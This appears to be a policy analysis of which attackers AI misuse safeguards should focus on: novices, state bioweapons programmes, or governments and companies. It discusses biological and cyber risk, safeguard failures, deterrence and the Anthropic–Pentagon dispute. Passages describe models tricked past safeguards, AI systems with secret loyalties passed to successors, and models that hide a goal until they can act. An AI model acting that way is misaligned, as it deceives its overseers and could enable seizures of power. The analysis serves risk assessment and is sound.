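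Deterrence also depends on knowing who attacked, which could become harder as more people gain the ability to attack. Investigators have a short list of suspects when only a few governments can make a weapon, but if a million people can, a government could more easily pass off its own attack as a terrorist's. Helping novices could therefore also weaken the restraint on states, which strengthens the case for preventing such help. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) go further in *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, arguing that threats of punishment and efforts to deny attackers success are both increasingly insufficient as abilities once confined to state-sponsored programmes spread.

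RAND defines a high-consequence event as one roughly ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic, or worse. Even on the official count of about seven million COVID-19 deaths, that means about 70 million deaths, far above the ten million at the top of Righetti's range for a lone-attacker epidemic. RAND's trade-off is about how to stop different attackers, and it doesn't imply that a lone attacker is as likely as a state to cause a catastrophe of that size.

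### What companies can control and measure

Small attackers who can't train a model also depend on AI companies, which can refuse a request, block an answer or close an account. A major state can build its own model or try to steal one. The same safeguard therefore prevents more harm when it is aimed at attackers who have no alternative.

How much more small attackers can do with AI depends on whether its safeguards work. According to Amodei, users can trick any model into ignoring its training, so Anthropic added classifiers that detect and block answers about biological weapons. These account for nearly 5% of the cost of running some models. He considers them highly robust, but not every company uses them, and when he wrote, no rule required companies to keep them. A company could save money by dropping its classifiers and leave others exposed to the risk.

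Dille (2026), in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*, reported that safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok failed to stop investigators from developing detailed attack plans. The investigators worked for the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress. A plan is much less than a weapon, but their success weakens the claim that companies can reliably block attackers who depend on their models.

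Novices are also easier to study. A company can recruit hundreds of people with little training for a trial, as Amazon did, but it can't recruit a state weapons programme, and the world has too few leading virologists for a large trial. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to write attack plans using the internet, and one group also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans. Anthropic acknowledges that helping non-experts is far from the only way AI could add to biological risk, and that governments know more about what attackers intend. It describes the danger as low in probability but high in impact, and says its own staff disagree about how large the danger is.

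It makes sense to study novices first because a model's effect on them is easier to measure, but that is a poor reason to study only them. A trial can show that a model helps novices, but not that it helps them more than other people, or that it would lead to more deaths when used by novices than by a trained team. A company that bases its priorities on what it can test may also mistake a lack of data on experts for a sign that the danger from them is small.

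### Why biology and cyber attacks

AI could help with many crimes, but safety rules repeatedly focus on biology and hacking. Anthropic found that every safety framework the leading developers had published by July 2025 mentioned biological risk. Three features shared by the two fields explain much of the attention: the harm can spread by itself, the weapon is cheap to copy, and much of what an attacker needs is text or code.

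Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, bases his warnings on the fact that diseases spread by themselves. In *How a deliberate pandemic could crush societies* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), he points out that every past plague spread from a single individual. An attacker who started several at once could do far more damage than nature or an accident has. *Delay, Detect, Defend*, his paper for the Geneva security institute GCSP, compares pandemic agents with nuclear weapons, which governments have gone to immense lengths to keep from terrorists. Yet COVID-19, a relatively mild pandemic, killed more people than any nuclear device has, and Esvelt expects pandemic agents to be far more accessible than nuclear weapons.

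A bomb maker who wants twice the damage usually needs about twice the material. A virus copies itself in the people it infects, so a small team could in principle cause as many deaths as a large one. Malicious software can also copy itself from machine to machine, at almost no cost. For both, the size of the attacker's organisation limits the harm much less than it does for conventional or nuclear weapons.

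Language models produce text and code, and in hacking the code can itself be the weapon. In biology, a model supplies instructions, and the attacker still needs materials, equipment and people to do the lab work. Anthropic argues that these physical barriers have been weakening for reasons unrelated to AI, including cheaper DNA, standard laboratory kits and easily available equipment. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, put the cost of synthesising a pathogen at less than $100,000, which is within the budget of some small attackers. As materials get cheaper, lack of knowledge becomes a larger part of what holds attackers back, and AI can supply that knowledge.

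Defence is slower than attack in biology. Amodei notes that a disease spreads without further effort, whereas governments have to detect it, develop treatments and vaccinate large populations. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a summary of a RAND study of attack and defence, concludes that attackers currently have the advantage. Defenders are ahead only in their access to money, equipment and open science, and cheaper biotechnology and AI could erode that lead. Scharfman and Strahle add that AI can improve an attacker's tools much faster than anyone can build the physical infrastructure for defence. Their argument covers both well-resourced states and poorly resourced attackers.

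Amodei ranks cyber attacks below biological ones, although only cyber attacks have been led by AI so far. Cyber attacks are much less likely to kill people, and he sees some hope that defenders will keep up, since they can use AI too. Later in 2026, he treated cyber risks as the more urgent, writing that biological risks might soon follow the cyber risks of models such as Mythos.

The argument about motive and ability is also much weaker for hacking, because many criminals already have both the skill to hack and a financial motive. The threat of retaliation doesn't stop states from hacking either, and the large AI-led attacks that Amodei mentions included state-sponsored espionage. The main remaining reason to put small attackers first in cyber is their number. AI could let many more people attack, and let each of them attack more targets, but states can use the same automation.

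### How long the safeguards last

The argument that small attackers depend on a company's service holds only while they have no equally good alternative. As of late 2026, open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove, trail the leading commercial models by some months. A model that a company can control today may therefore have a downloadable equivalent within a year, and a lone attacker without the hardware to run it can rent some.

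Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was the best open-weight model at the start of December 2026, according to the ranking that Sebastian Raschka discusses in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. It had removed material on cyber attacks from the training data, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This is one of the few precautions that can outlast the release of a model's weights, because users can't simply switch it off. It lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so the precaution removed only about a sixth of the improvement.

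People who want small attackers put first think AI is close to a dangerous level of ability in biology. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that models without safeguards were probably approaching the point where they could help someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not biology, through the whole process of making a weapon. In July, the Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) described language models as able to give meaningful technical guidance across that process. Guerra was more cautious, telling Axios in August that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds.

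If they are right about the timing, other defences may arrive too late. The hardest of RAND's nine measures need more than four years to build, according to ScholarPeer, and several are weaker if the United States acts alone. Some could come sooner, such as a legal duty for DNA suppliers to check their orders. US federal law did not impose this duty when Amodei wrote, and he supports it. He cites an MIT test in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus.

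The short lag before comparable open-weight models appear makes the danger from small attackers more urgent, but it also limits what a company can achieve by guarding against them. Safeguards on a commercial model delay these attackers by months, and the value of that delay depends on what governments, DNA suppliers and health services do in that time. An open-weight release can then give small attackers the help that a company had refused them. A state with its own developers gains much less from the release, because it may already have a comparable model.

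## The case that state programmes and expert teams are neglected

A company's safeguards do little to stop a state that can build its own AI models or steal someone else's. Some critics see this as a reason to focus more on states. In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) complain that the field is "overly focused" on a lone terrorist who uses AI to make a virus. Rebecca Hersman used to head the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the US military's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction, and Cassidy Nelson is a biosecurity researcher. They welcome companies' work on pandemic risks but think other dangers have had too little attention.

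They argue that states and organised terrorist groups get much less scrutiny than individuals. Company rules only partly support this. Most developers that describe a biological attacker also have a threshold for experts, although Anthropic's threshold no longer mentions states. Research on states is at an early stage. *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026) drew on five workshops with specialists in AI safety and deterrence to produce a list of research priorities, which suggests that basic questions about AI and deterrence are still open.

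Hersman and Nelson also argue that a test for pandemic viruses can't replace tests for other weapons. The nerve gas sarin, explosives, and germs that don't spread from person to person all take different steps to make and use. Amazon's experiment, in which one model passed the uplift test in only one of four fields, supports this. They add that someone who asks an AI system about chemical weapons today may be rehearsing for a biological attack, so a company that watches only for pandemics could miss an early warning. Attackers do switch between weapons, as Aum Shinrikyo did. But this argument is more about which weapons to test for than which attackers to focus on. A lone person is more likely to manage a bomb than a virus, so the argument supports testing for more kinds of weapons but doesn't show that states deserve priority.

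Finally, they complain that companies lack the secret intelligence needed to judge who is trying to build what. Governments have that intelligence but know less about the models and can't see which users behave suspiciously. CNAS's *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024) quotes Jeff Alstott, a former White House technology official, who told Congress in 2023 that classified records contained "fairly recent close-ish calls" in which non-state attackers tried to use biological weapons on a large scale. If he is right, companies have been estimating the danger without some of the most relevant cases. But because his example concerns non-state attackers, secret evidence could support the present focus on small attackers as easily as weaken it.

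### Why experts may gain first

A related argument is that experts can get more out of an AI system than novices can. An expert knows what to ask, notices when an answer is wrong and can fill in what is missing. Many experts also have a laboratory. Patchy advice may therefore be valuable to a virologist who is stuck on one step, even if it is useless to a novice.

Hersman and Nelson describe a demonstration that fits this pattern, although they use it to show how far AI has lowered the barriers. In 2023 Rocco Casagrande brought a dozen test tubes to a White House office building, where he was to brief officials. The tubes held ingredients that could cause a pandemic if assembled correctly, and he said a chatbot had given him the recipe. But Casagrande was a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, so he could judge whether the chatbot was right, which a novice with the same answers could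 not have done.

Partial help could matter more in expert hands, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an attack takes ten steps. An expert has a 95% chance of success at each of nine steps and a 10% chance at the hardest one, or about 6% overall. A novice has a 40% chance at each of the nine and the same 10% chance at the hardest, or about 1 in 38,000 overall. If an AI system raises the chance at the hardest step to 50% for both, each becomes five times as likely to succeed, but the expert's overall chance is now about 32% and the novice's about 1 in 7,600. Giving the system to one expert therefore adds about as many expected successes as giving it to 2,400 novices. By Righetti's counts, there are roughly 1,500 people without a laboratory biology doctorate for each person who has one, so in this example the system adds more danger through experts even if everyone is equally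 willing to attack.

Righetti's estimates give the opposite result because he assumes an AI system that coaches people through the whole process. The disagreement is therefore partly about timing. If models can help with single steps before they can teach the whole sequence, experts will benefit first and novices later. A company that waits for novices to succeed in a trial could by then have released several models useful to experts. OpenAI's ratings followed this order. Its concern about o1-preview was that it could help experts, and it began to treat models as possibly able to help novices only later.

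This matters less if a developer, out of caution, applies its classifiers before it reaches the novice threshold, because they also block many requests from experts. It also matters less if few experts want to attack, since helping them earlier would then do little harm. But attackers with some training have existed, including Ivins and the scientists in Aum Shinrikyo. The people of most concern may be those with a relevant degree who lack one particular skill, rather than novices or leading virologists.

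Experts are also harder to test, because their experience varies so much that two small groups are seldom comparable. One remedy is to compare each expert's results on two similar tasks, one done with AI and one without. Half the experts would start with AI and half without, so that practice on the first task did not distort the comparison.

### What states have done and what the US accuses them of

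State programmes bring together experts, laboratories and money. The Soviet Union had the largest known biological weapons programme. It joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, in 1975 but secretly kept expanding the programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an outwardly civilian organisation with tens of thousands of employees, which also made vaccines and medicines. Defectors such as Ken Alibek, once its deputy head, described cover stories and strict limits on what each employee could learn. By their accounts, most staff did not know that the aim was to make weapons.

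This history suggests a weakness in safeguards that screen requests one at a time. A novice may have to ask for help with the whole job, which makes the purpose easier to recognise. A state can divide the job among hundreds of scientists, each asking a question that looks like vaccine research. If trained biologists inside Biopreparat could not tell what their work was for, a classifier screening a few of their questions might not do much better.

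President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the Soviet programme in April 1992, so its existence is established. Russia and the United States disagree about what happened to it afterwards. In its April 2025 report on compliance with arms control treaties in 2024, the US State Department (2025) makes accusations of varying strength against four countries.

| Country | US finding | Main grounds | What the country has declared |
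|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Has an offensive programme and is violating the treaty | Russia absorbed the Soviet programme and is renovating a military virology institute at Sergiyev Posad | Has reported "nothing new to declare" about its biodefence research |
| North Korea | Has a dedicated national offensive programme and is violating the treaty | It can produce bacteria, viruses and toxins and edit genes | Reported in 1990 that it had nothing relevant to declare, and nothing since |
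| Iran | Has not given up its intention to do offensive research | Toxin research, and the capacity to produce toxins on demand | Says it has done only "some defensive studies" |
| China | Had an offensive programme until at least the late 1980s; its present work raises concerns | Military research on toxins, including marine toxins | Reports every year but has never disclosed an offensive programme |

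The State Department alleges a current offensive programme only in Russia and North Korea. It acknowledges that permitted and prohibited research in Iran are hard to tell apart, and it doesn't know whether Iran's leaders have ordered scientists to keep a weapons option open. It also lacks the information to determine whether China eliminated its old programme.

The public version of the State Department's compliance report gives conclusions and some grounds for them, but leaves much of the evidence to classified versions. *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, from the Federation of American Scientists, criticised an earlier edition for offering little evidence. US intelligence on such weapons has also been badly wrong before, most famously about Iraq in 2003. Outsiders therefore have good reason to treat the findings as serious accusations by a well-informed rival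 rather than as proof.

The newer *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (March 2026), from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, is broadly consistent with these findings. It judges that China, North Korea and Russia can probably produce and use traditional biological agents, and that Russian scientists are still developing new chemical and biological capabilities. It also judges that, before the American military operation against Iran early in 2026, Iran still intended to do offensive research.

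The evidence that any of these programmes uses AI is much weaker. The State Department mentions AI in just one of its four biological findings, the one on China, where it says only that China is probably "capable of using" publicly available tools for work related to biological weapons. That is a judgement about ability, and it would be true of almost any country with trained biologists. Anyone can obtain these tools, so a company's rules for its own chatbot would not affect them.

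States have already shown that they are willing to carry out cyber attacks. ODNI describes China as the most active and persistent cyber threat to American networks and estimates that North Korea gains at least $1 billion a year from cryptocurrency thefts and other financial crimes. State hackers can also gain access to critical infrastructure long before they use that access. If AI makes these teams faster or better, the number of attacks could rise immediately.

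### Why states might hold back

For biology, the usual reply to Hersman and Nelson is that states have little use for the weapons. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, argues that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, because they are unpredictable and just as likely to infect the attacker. He thinks AI makes sophisticated weapons easier to design but doesn't change these drawbacks. In support, he wrongly claims that nobody has used a biological weapon except in a salad bar and a subway car. Japan spread plague and other diseases in China during the Second World War, and someone sent anthrax through the post in 2001. Even so, states have built these weapons far more often than they have used them.

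Biological weapons are hard to aim mainly when they cause diseases that spread. A toxin, or a germ that doesn't pass between people, stays closer to its target. According to ODNI, most states with chemical or biological programmes developed their weapons for limited purposes, such as killing particular people and supporting special military operations. ODNI also warns that new technologies could help states make agents that damage crops or equipment. None of these uses requires a weapon that can cause a pandemic, so a state's reluctance to start one offers little protection against them.

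AI could also make biological weapons easier to target. CNAS considered whether AI might let advanced programmes design diseases that affect only certain regions or genetic groups. A state could then sabotage a rival's food supply or weaken its population with less risk to its own. CNAS called this speculative in 2024 and noted that scientists might never overcome the technical obstacles. If they did, states would lose one of their main reasons for restraint long before small attackers did.

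A state's virologists would probably gain little from a chatbot's basic instruction, but they might gain more from AI that helps with design. Lewis notes that in August 2026 American researchers used AI to design new viruses, intended only to fight bacteria. The same kind of research tool could help a weapons team. States also differ in what they lack. The State Department says North Korea improves its capabilities by working with other countries and buying equipment abroad. AI could replace some of that foreign expertise, but none of the equipment. Russia inherited a large programme, so it would need this help less.

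### Where deterrence is weak

Fear of retaliation, the other main reason for restraint, deters an attacker only if it expects to lose more than it gains. Suppose a government values a secret attack at 10, on an arbitrary scale, and would lose 100 if its enemies traced the attack and retaliated. It should hold back if it thinks the chance of retaliation is above 10%. If its estimate falls from 50% to 5%, the expected loss falls from 50 to 5 and the attack becomes attractive, even though the retaliation would be just as severe.

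Biological attacks are hard to trace because an outbreak can look natural and symptoms may appear days after infection. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. Hersman and Nelson warn that AI could help attackers hide evidence of their involvement and get around export controls. AI may also help investigators. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want the United States to build a national system for tracing outbreaks, and to turn FELIX, a government research programme that looks for signs of genetic engineering, into a permanent service. Such signs could show that someone had altered a virus, but investigators would usually need other intelligence to identify the culprit.

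A mistaken answer is also dangerous. Lewis recalls that the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after satellite images and soil samples seemed to link it to weapons production. A government that fears such a mistake may wait for better evidence, and an attacker can count on the delay.

Even when investigators trace an attack, the response may be too weak to deter the next one. ODNI says Russia's intelligence services have used Novichok nerve agents in two assassination attempts since 2018, and its army has used chemicals in thousands of attacks on Ukrainian forces since 2022. Russia denies using chemical weapons. If ODNI is right, blame and sanctions did not stop Russia from using them repeatedly on a small scale. A threat to retaliate for an attack that kills thousands is more believable than a threat to retaliate for a poisoning, so deterrence is less likely to stop states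 from using such weapons in small attacks.

Deterrence also depends on a government expecting to survive. A leader about to lose power, and perhaps his life, has much less to lose from retaliation. ODNI expects Russia to keep respecting the norm against large-scale use of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons unless the war in Ukraine changes significantly. It thinks North Korea might use chemical weapons in a conflict or a secret attack. Iraq had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents by the 1991 Gulf War and did not use them. This is only weak evidence of how a leader facing overthrow would act, because the coalition stopped short of removing Saddam Hussein.

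A collapsing state may also lose control of its scientists and stocks. Someone could then sell or steal material that a small group could not have made itself, and the threat of retaliation against the original owner would not deter the thief. Material can be taken in a stable country too. The FBI concluded that Ivins had used anthrax from his own army laboratory. A state programme therefore adds to the danger from small attackers, who may depend on it for a weapon.

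Accidents are the clearest gap, because deterrence cannot prevent something nobody intends. The Soviet anthrax release at Sverdlovsk was an accident. CNAS observed in 2024 that high-risk laboratories and dangerous incidents were both becoming more common, including in legitimate research. If AI lets a weapons programme create and test more strains, each extra experiment adds another chance of an escape, and secrecy would slow the response. When an employee died at a Russian plague research institute in 2026, officials gave conflicting accounts, according to the Atlantic Council's *Five things to know about the death at Russia’s anti-plague laboratory* (2026). The death is not evidence of weapons work, but similar confusion after the escape of a dangerous strain could lead to more deaths.

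These cases show that fear of retaliation is a poor reason to leave states out of the analysis, especially because the largest possible harm may come from a release that no government wanted. They don't show that a state is likely to cause a catastrophe with AI.

### What guarding against states would take

Safeguards against novices mostly work by refusing dangerous requests from everyone. Legitimate scientists need some of the same help as a state weapons team, so a developer that wants to serve only the scientists has to know who is asking. It could reserve the most sensitive help for users whose identity and employer it has checked. That would stop many impostors, but a state can supply people who hold real university posts and have plausible projects. The checks would have to cover an institution's links to the military, and even then a researcher in a programme like Biopreparat might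 honestly describe the work as medical. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend that suppliers of DNA, and of the desktop machines that make it, check their customers. These checks would also work better against a small group than against a government that can make these products itself.

Protecting the model from theft matters more if the feared user is a state. Google's case for modest security at its biological threshold then fails, and the developer needs defences against the world's best hackers. It needs them before release, because its newest models may be more capable than anything it sells and nobody can recall a stolen copy. But stopping a theft only delays a state until it can build or download a comparable model. The delay could still be valuable if the model is the first one able to do original weapons research.

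Companies would need help from governments to learn which users and institutions to worry about. Hersman and Nelson propose teams of government and company staff with security clearances, who would combine classified intelligence with what developers know about their models and users. Such a team might recognise that several harmless-looking accounts belonged to one military institute. The team would also give a government access to private data about users, many of them foreign, and the public would have trouble checking the team's conclusions. Companies based in different countries would probably end up working with rival governments.

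Finding and removing existing weapons is another defence that no AI company can provide, and it needs steady public money. Koblentz (2026) reports in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

The Biological Weapons Convention should in principle do the most to restrain states, because it prohibits their weapons programmes. But Prior (2026), in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, points out that it has no independent inspectors to check compliance. Inspection is harder than for nuclear weapons because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons. Lewis mentions that earlier negotiators even considered restrictions on breweries. Annett (2026), in *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention*, suggests using AI to look for unusual patterns in data related to weapons programmes,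 but wants people to make the final judgement on whether a country has broken the treaty. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that efforts to strengthen the treaty must also cover AI and threats to agriculture and equipment.

Talks on verification broke down in 2001, and the treaty's members put the subject back on the agenda only in 2022, when they set up a working group. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), by the long-time observer Richard Guthrie, reports that in August the treaty's support staff counted 93.5% of the draft text as settled or nearly settled. The group had only five working days left, in December, before its mandate expired. The draft's passages on verification mainly list possible topics for future discussion, so even a successful December session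 would leave inspections a long way off.

Lewis doubts that governments could agree on a separate treaty to limit AI in biological weapons. He argues that the Cold War agreements grew out of a fear both sides shared, whereas China and Russia now seem unwilling to discuss AI's dangers seriously with the United States. An agreement without China would have little value, and every extra participant would make agreement harder to reach.

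Guthrie expects that if the working group fails, many governments will be reluctant to spend another four years on the same process. Some delegates have begun to ask whether another forum would work better. Guthrie suggests the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons in war and could be a basis for investigating alleged attacks. But the protocol does not ban making or keeping the weapons, so it would offer little protection against a secret programme before an attack or accidental release.

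## The case that governments and companies in good standing are neglected

Some critics worry more about governments, companies and official bodies that act openly and with legal standing than about secret weapons programmes, which few people would publicly defend because they break treaties. These legitimate actors might use AI to watch a whole population, fight with few soldiers, or take power from the institutions meant to restrain them. Rules that keep AI away from criminals and terrorists would do little to prevent this, because the people involved run the AI companies or buy from them.

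Most of the harm these critics fear falls outside cyber and biological attacks. The main overlap is hacking, which governments already do and which a plotter could use to seize control of an army's machines. The critics also complain, more broadly, that people who work on AI safety now use "misuse" mainly for what outsiders do.

### Whom the definition of misuse leaves out

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind hopes to prevent severe harm from very capable AI. It defines misuse as a user deliberately getting an AI system to cause harm "against the intent of the developer". It defines misalignment as the system itself knowingly doing harm that the developer didn't intend, and a mistake as the system causing harm without knowing it will. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations and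 AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour or one system would not have prevented the harm. The paper's plan covers only misuse and misalignment.

Suppose a developer sells a model to a police force, knowing the police will use it to list the government's critics. This definition doesn't count that use as misuse, because the customer does what the developer intended. Or suppose a chief executive orders engineers to build a model that secretly serves his own interests. The model behaves as its developer intended, so this is neither misalignment nor a mistake. It isn't a structural risk either, since one person could have prevented it. The definition of misuse would cover an employee who used the model against the company's wishes, but not the people who decide what the company wishes.

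The DeepMind team acknowledges that its categories are not exhaustive. It groups risks by the defences they need, and a developer can't easily defend a model against misuse by the developer itself. The grouping is reasonable for an engineering plan but a poor list of everything that could go wrong. It also affects which safeguards are chosen. For example, the paper proposes restricting dangerous abilities to "vetted user groups", and a government ministry would probably pass the vetting.

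In *Position*, a paper on how developers' methods could serve censors, Ball and Hackemann (2026) instead define misuse by its effects. They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see the decision nor challenge it. This definition covers developers and their approved customers, but it is harder to apply. The second criterion might cover much ordinary advertising, and they accept that societies disagree about where free speech ends.

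The second *International AI Safety Report* (2026) has a similar gap. Bengio and colleagues divide malicious use into crime, manipulation, cyber attacks, and biological and chemical risks, with no section on repression or the seizure of power. They deliberately narrowed the report to risks from the most advanced AI and left wider concerns, such as human rights, to others, including a United Nations panel.

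### What government customers may do

A company's usage policy can openly exempt governments from some restrictions. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's policy for US military users of its model Claude had fewer restrictions in January 2026 than its policy for ordinary customers. The military policy allowed offensive cyber operations, the analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that kill without human control.

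Anthropic may therefore sell a military the kind of hacking help that it tries to deny to criminals. Some exemptions are justified. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, has to ask about dangerous diseases in order to fight epidemics. In 2025, the ordinary version of Claude refused some of the agency's requests, and Anthropic had to arrange suitable access.

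The exemption also removes most of Anthropic's means of control. Ordinary versions of Claude have safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes interrupt it. The government version only records a risk score for each request. Anthropic can't see those scores or how the military uses the model, and it can enforce the two remaining bans only through the contract. The surveillance ban protects only Americans, so it would not stop a government from using Claude to watch the population of another country.

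In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the US defence department, ordered that all the department's contracts for AI services permit "any lawful use". A supplier that signs such a contract can no longer use its own policy to restrict military use beyond what the law requires.

### How AI could help leaders seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that a small group or even one person could use AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. Until now, even dictators have needed soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running, and any of them could refuse. AI that could do these jobs would remove the need for their cooperation. Very few people might control that AI, because only a handful of organisations can afford to build the leading systems and each is run by a small group. If AI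 speeds up AI research, one of these organisations could pull far ahead of the others.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the need for cooperation protects against a coup. Suppose a plot needs 200 people and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing and exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.95^200, or about 1 in 29,000. If AI replaces all but ten of them, that chance rises to about 60%. In real plots, people watch one another and often join once a coup seems to be winning, so the first figure is probably too low. Even so, replacing most of the people who might refuse makes a plot much more likely to succeed.

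Companies measure uplift as the skill a novice gains from AI. AI gives a ruler a different kind of help, a workforce that needs no persuading, which a trial comparing people's scores on a task would not detect.

Forethought describes three ways in which this could happen:

- **Open loyalty.** An army or government could install AI that obeys its leader. In one scenario, a country rushes robot soldiers into service during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. Nobody has to be planning a coup when they make that choice.
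- **Secret loyalty.** A chief executive could have a company's AI systems build successors that secretly serve him. Those successors could pass on the loyalty to later systems, some of which might end up in the army. Researchers have already built models that hide a goal until they can act on it.
- **Exclusive access.** Company leaders or officials could keep the strongest systems for themselves and use them to plan strategy, design weapons or hack into military machines. They might not need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

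All three depend on AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as planning and hacking. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that such systems were far beyond the AI of the time but could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. The first two also require governments or armies to rely on AI for work that people now do. But robot soldiers could make a coup harder if their makers trained them to refuse illegal orders more reliably than frightened conscripts do. Whether they would depends on who decides how to train them and who can check the result.

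Amodei shares this fear, and probably feels it more strongly than his fear of the lone attackers he describes in the same essay. He names four tools that could free autocrats from needing people to carry out their orders: autonomous weapons, surveillance, personalised propaganda, and AI that advises a leader on strategy.

He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger, because China combines advanced AI with an autocratic government that already uses AI surveillance. Democracies with advanced AI come second, other undemocratic countries with large data centres third, and AI companies fourth. He still wants democracies to have AI for their defence. He would rule out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, but accepts that autonomous weapons have legitimate uses and asks for great caution with them. He worries mainly that too few people would have "fingers on the button"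 of such weapons.

Part of this advice would benefit his own company. He wants the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and Anthropic sells to democratic governments. But he also includes his own industry among the dangers.

### Companies and control over answers

The same methods that stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a weapon can stop it from discussing a massacre. Ball and Hackemann make this point about alignment methods, the techniques developers use to make models follow chosen values, and describe three stages at which someone could choose the wrong values. A developer can remove material from the training data, train the model to prefer certain answers, or add hidden instructions and filters when people use it. Filtering the data is expensive but has the deepest effect, because the model never learns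 the missing material. Hidden instructions have only a superficial effect, though they are cheap and easy to change.

Chinese rules introduced in August 2023 require AI output to reflect "socialist core values". The regulator reportedly expects developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them concerning political ideology or criticism of the Communist Party. Some Western models also give censored answers in simplified Chinese, apparently because so much of the training text available in that script has been subject to government censorship.

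Ball and Hackemann also give American examples. The Trump administration has pressed companies to remove instructions about diversity from their models. Elon Musk announced that he would "fix" answers he disliked from Grok, his own company's chatbot, and its tone soon changed. These cases differ greatly in scale and in how much choice the developer had. They are good evidence that governments and owners try to control a model's answers, but they don't show how much those answers change what people believe.

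DeepMind's definition would not count any of the deliberate cases as misuse, because the developer made the change itself, willingly or under pressure. Defences against small attackers could also aid censorship, since an advance that helps a classifier recognise dangerous biology questions more accurately could help a censor recognise political ones. Ball and Hackemann recommend competition between models, better audits and public education, rather than an end to alignment research.

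Amodei warns that AI companies could use their products to manipulate their enormous numbers of users. He suggests that they publicly promise not to build or stockpile military hardware privately, and not to let single individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability. Fortune (2026) reported that he said in a podcast interview that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power was concentrating in the industry "almost by accident". Such promises need people who can enforce them, and he thinks ordinary corporate governance is probably inadequate for that.

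### Anthropic and the US defence department

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the department told Anthropic to remove all usage restrictions from Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

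According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Dario Amodei said that military decisions belonged to the department, not to private companies, and he repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers.

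The department thought a supplier should not add limits beyond those in the law. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which excludes a company from certain military purchases, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The judge later pointed out that the label implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while using the Act implied it was essential to national security.

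Anthropic refused. On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with it. Formal designations followed in early March. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the case file linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding and said it could not reach or switch off a model once the department had installed it.

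The department had used two different laws, so the dispute went to two courts, which reached opposite results.

| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on sensitive military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a supply chain risk | An adversary who may sabotage or subvert a system | Anyone who may manipulate a product so as to deny its function, whatever the motive |
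| Free speech | The government unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism | The department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views |
| Result | Mainly for Anthropic; designation set aside | For the department, by two votes to one; designation stands |

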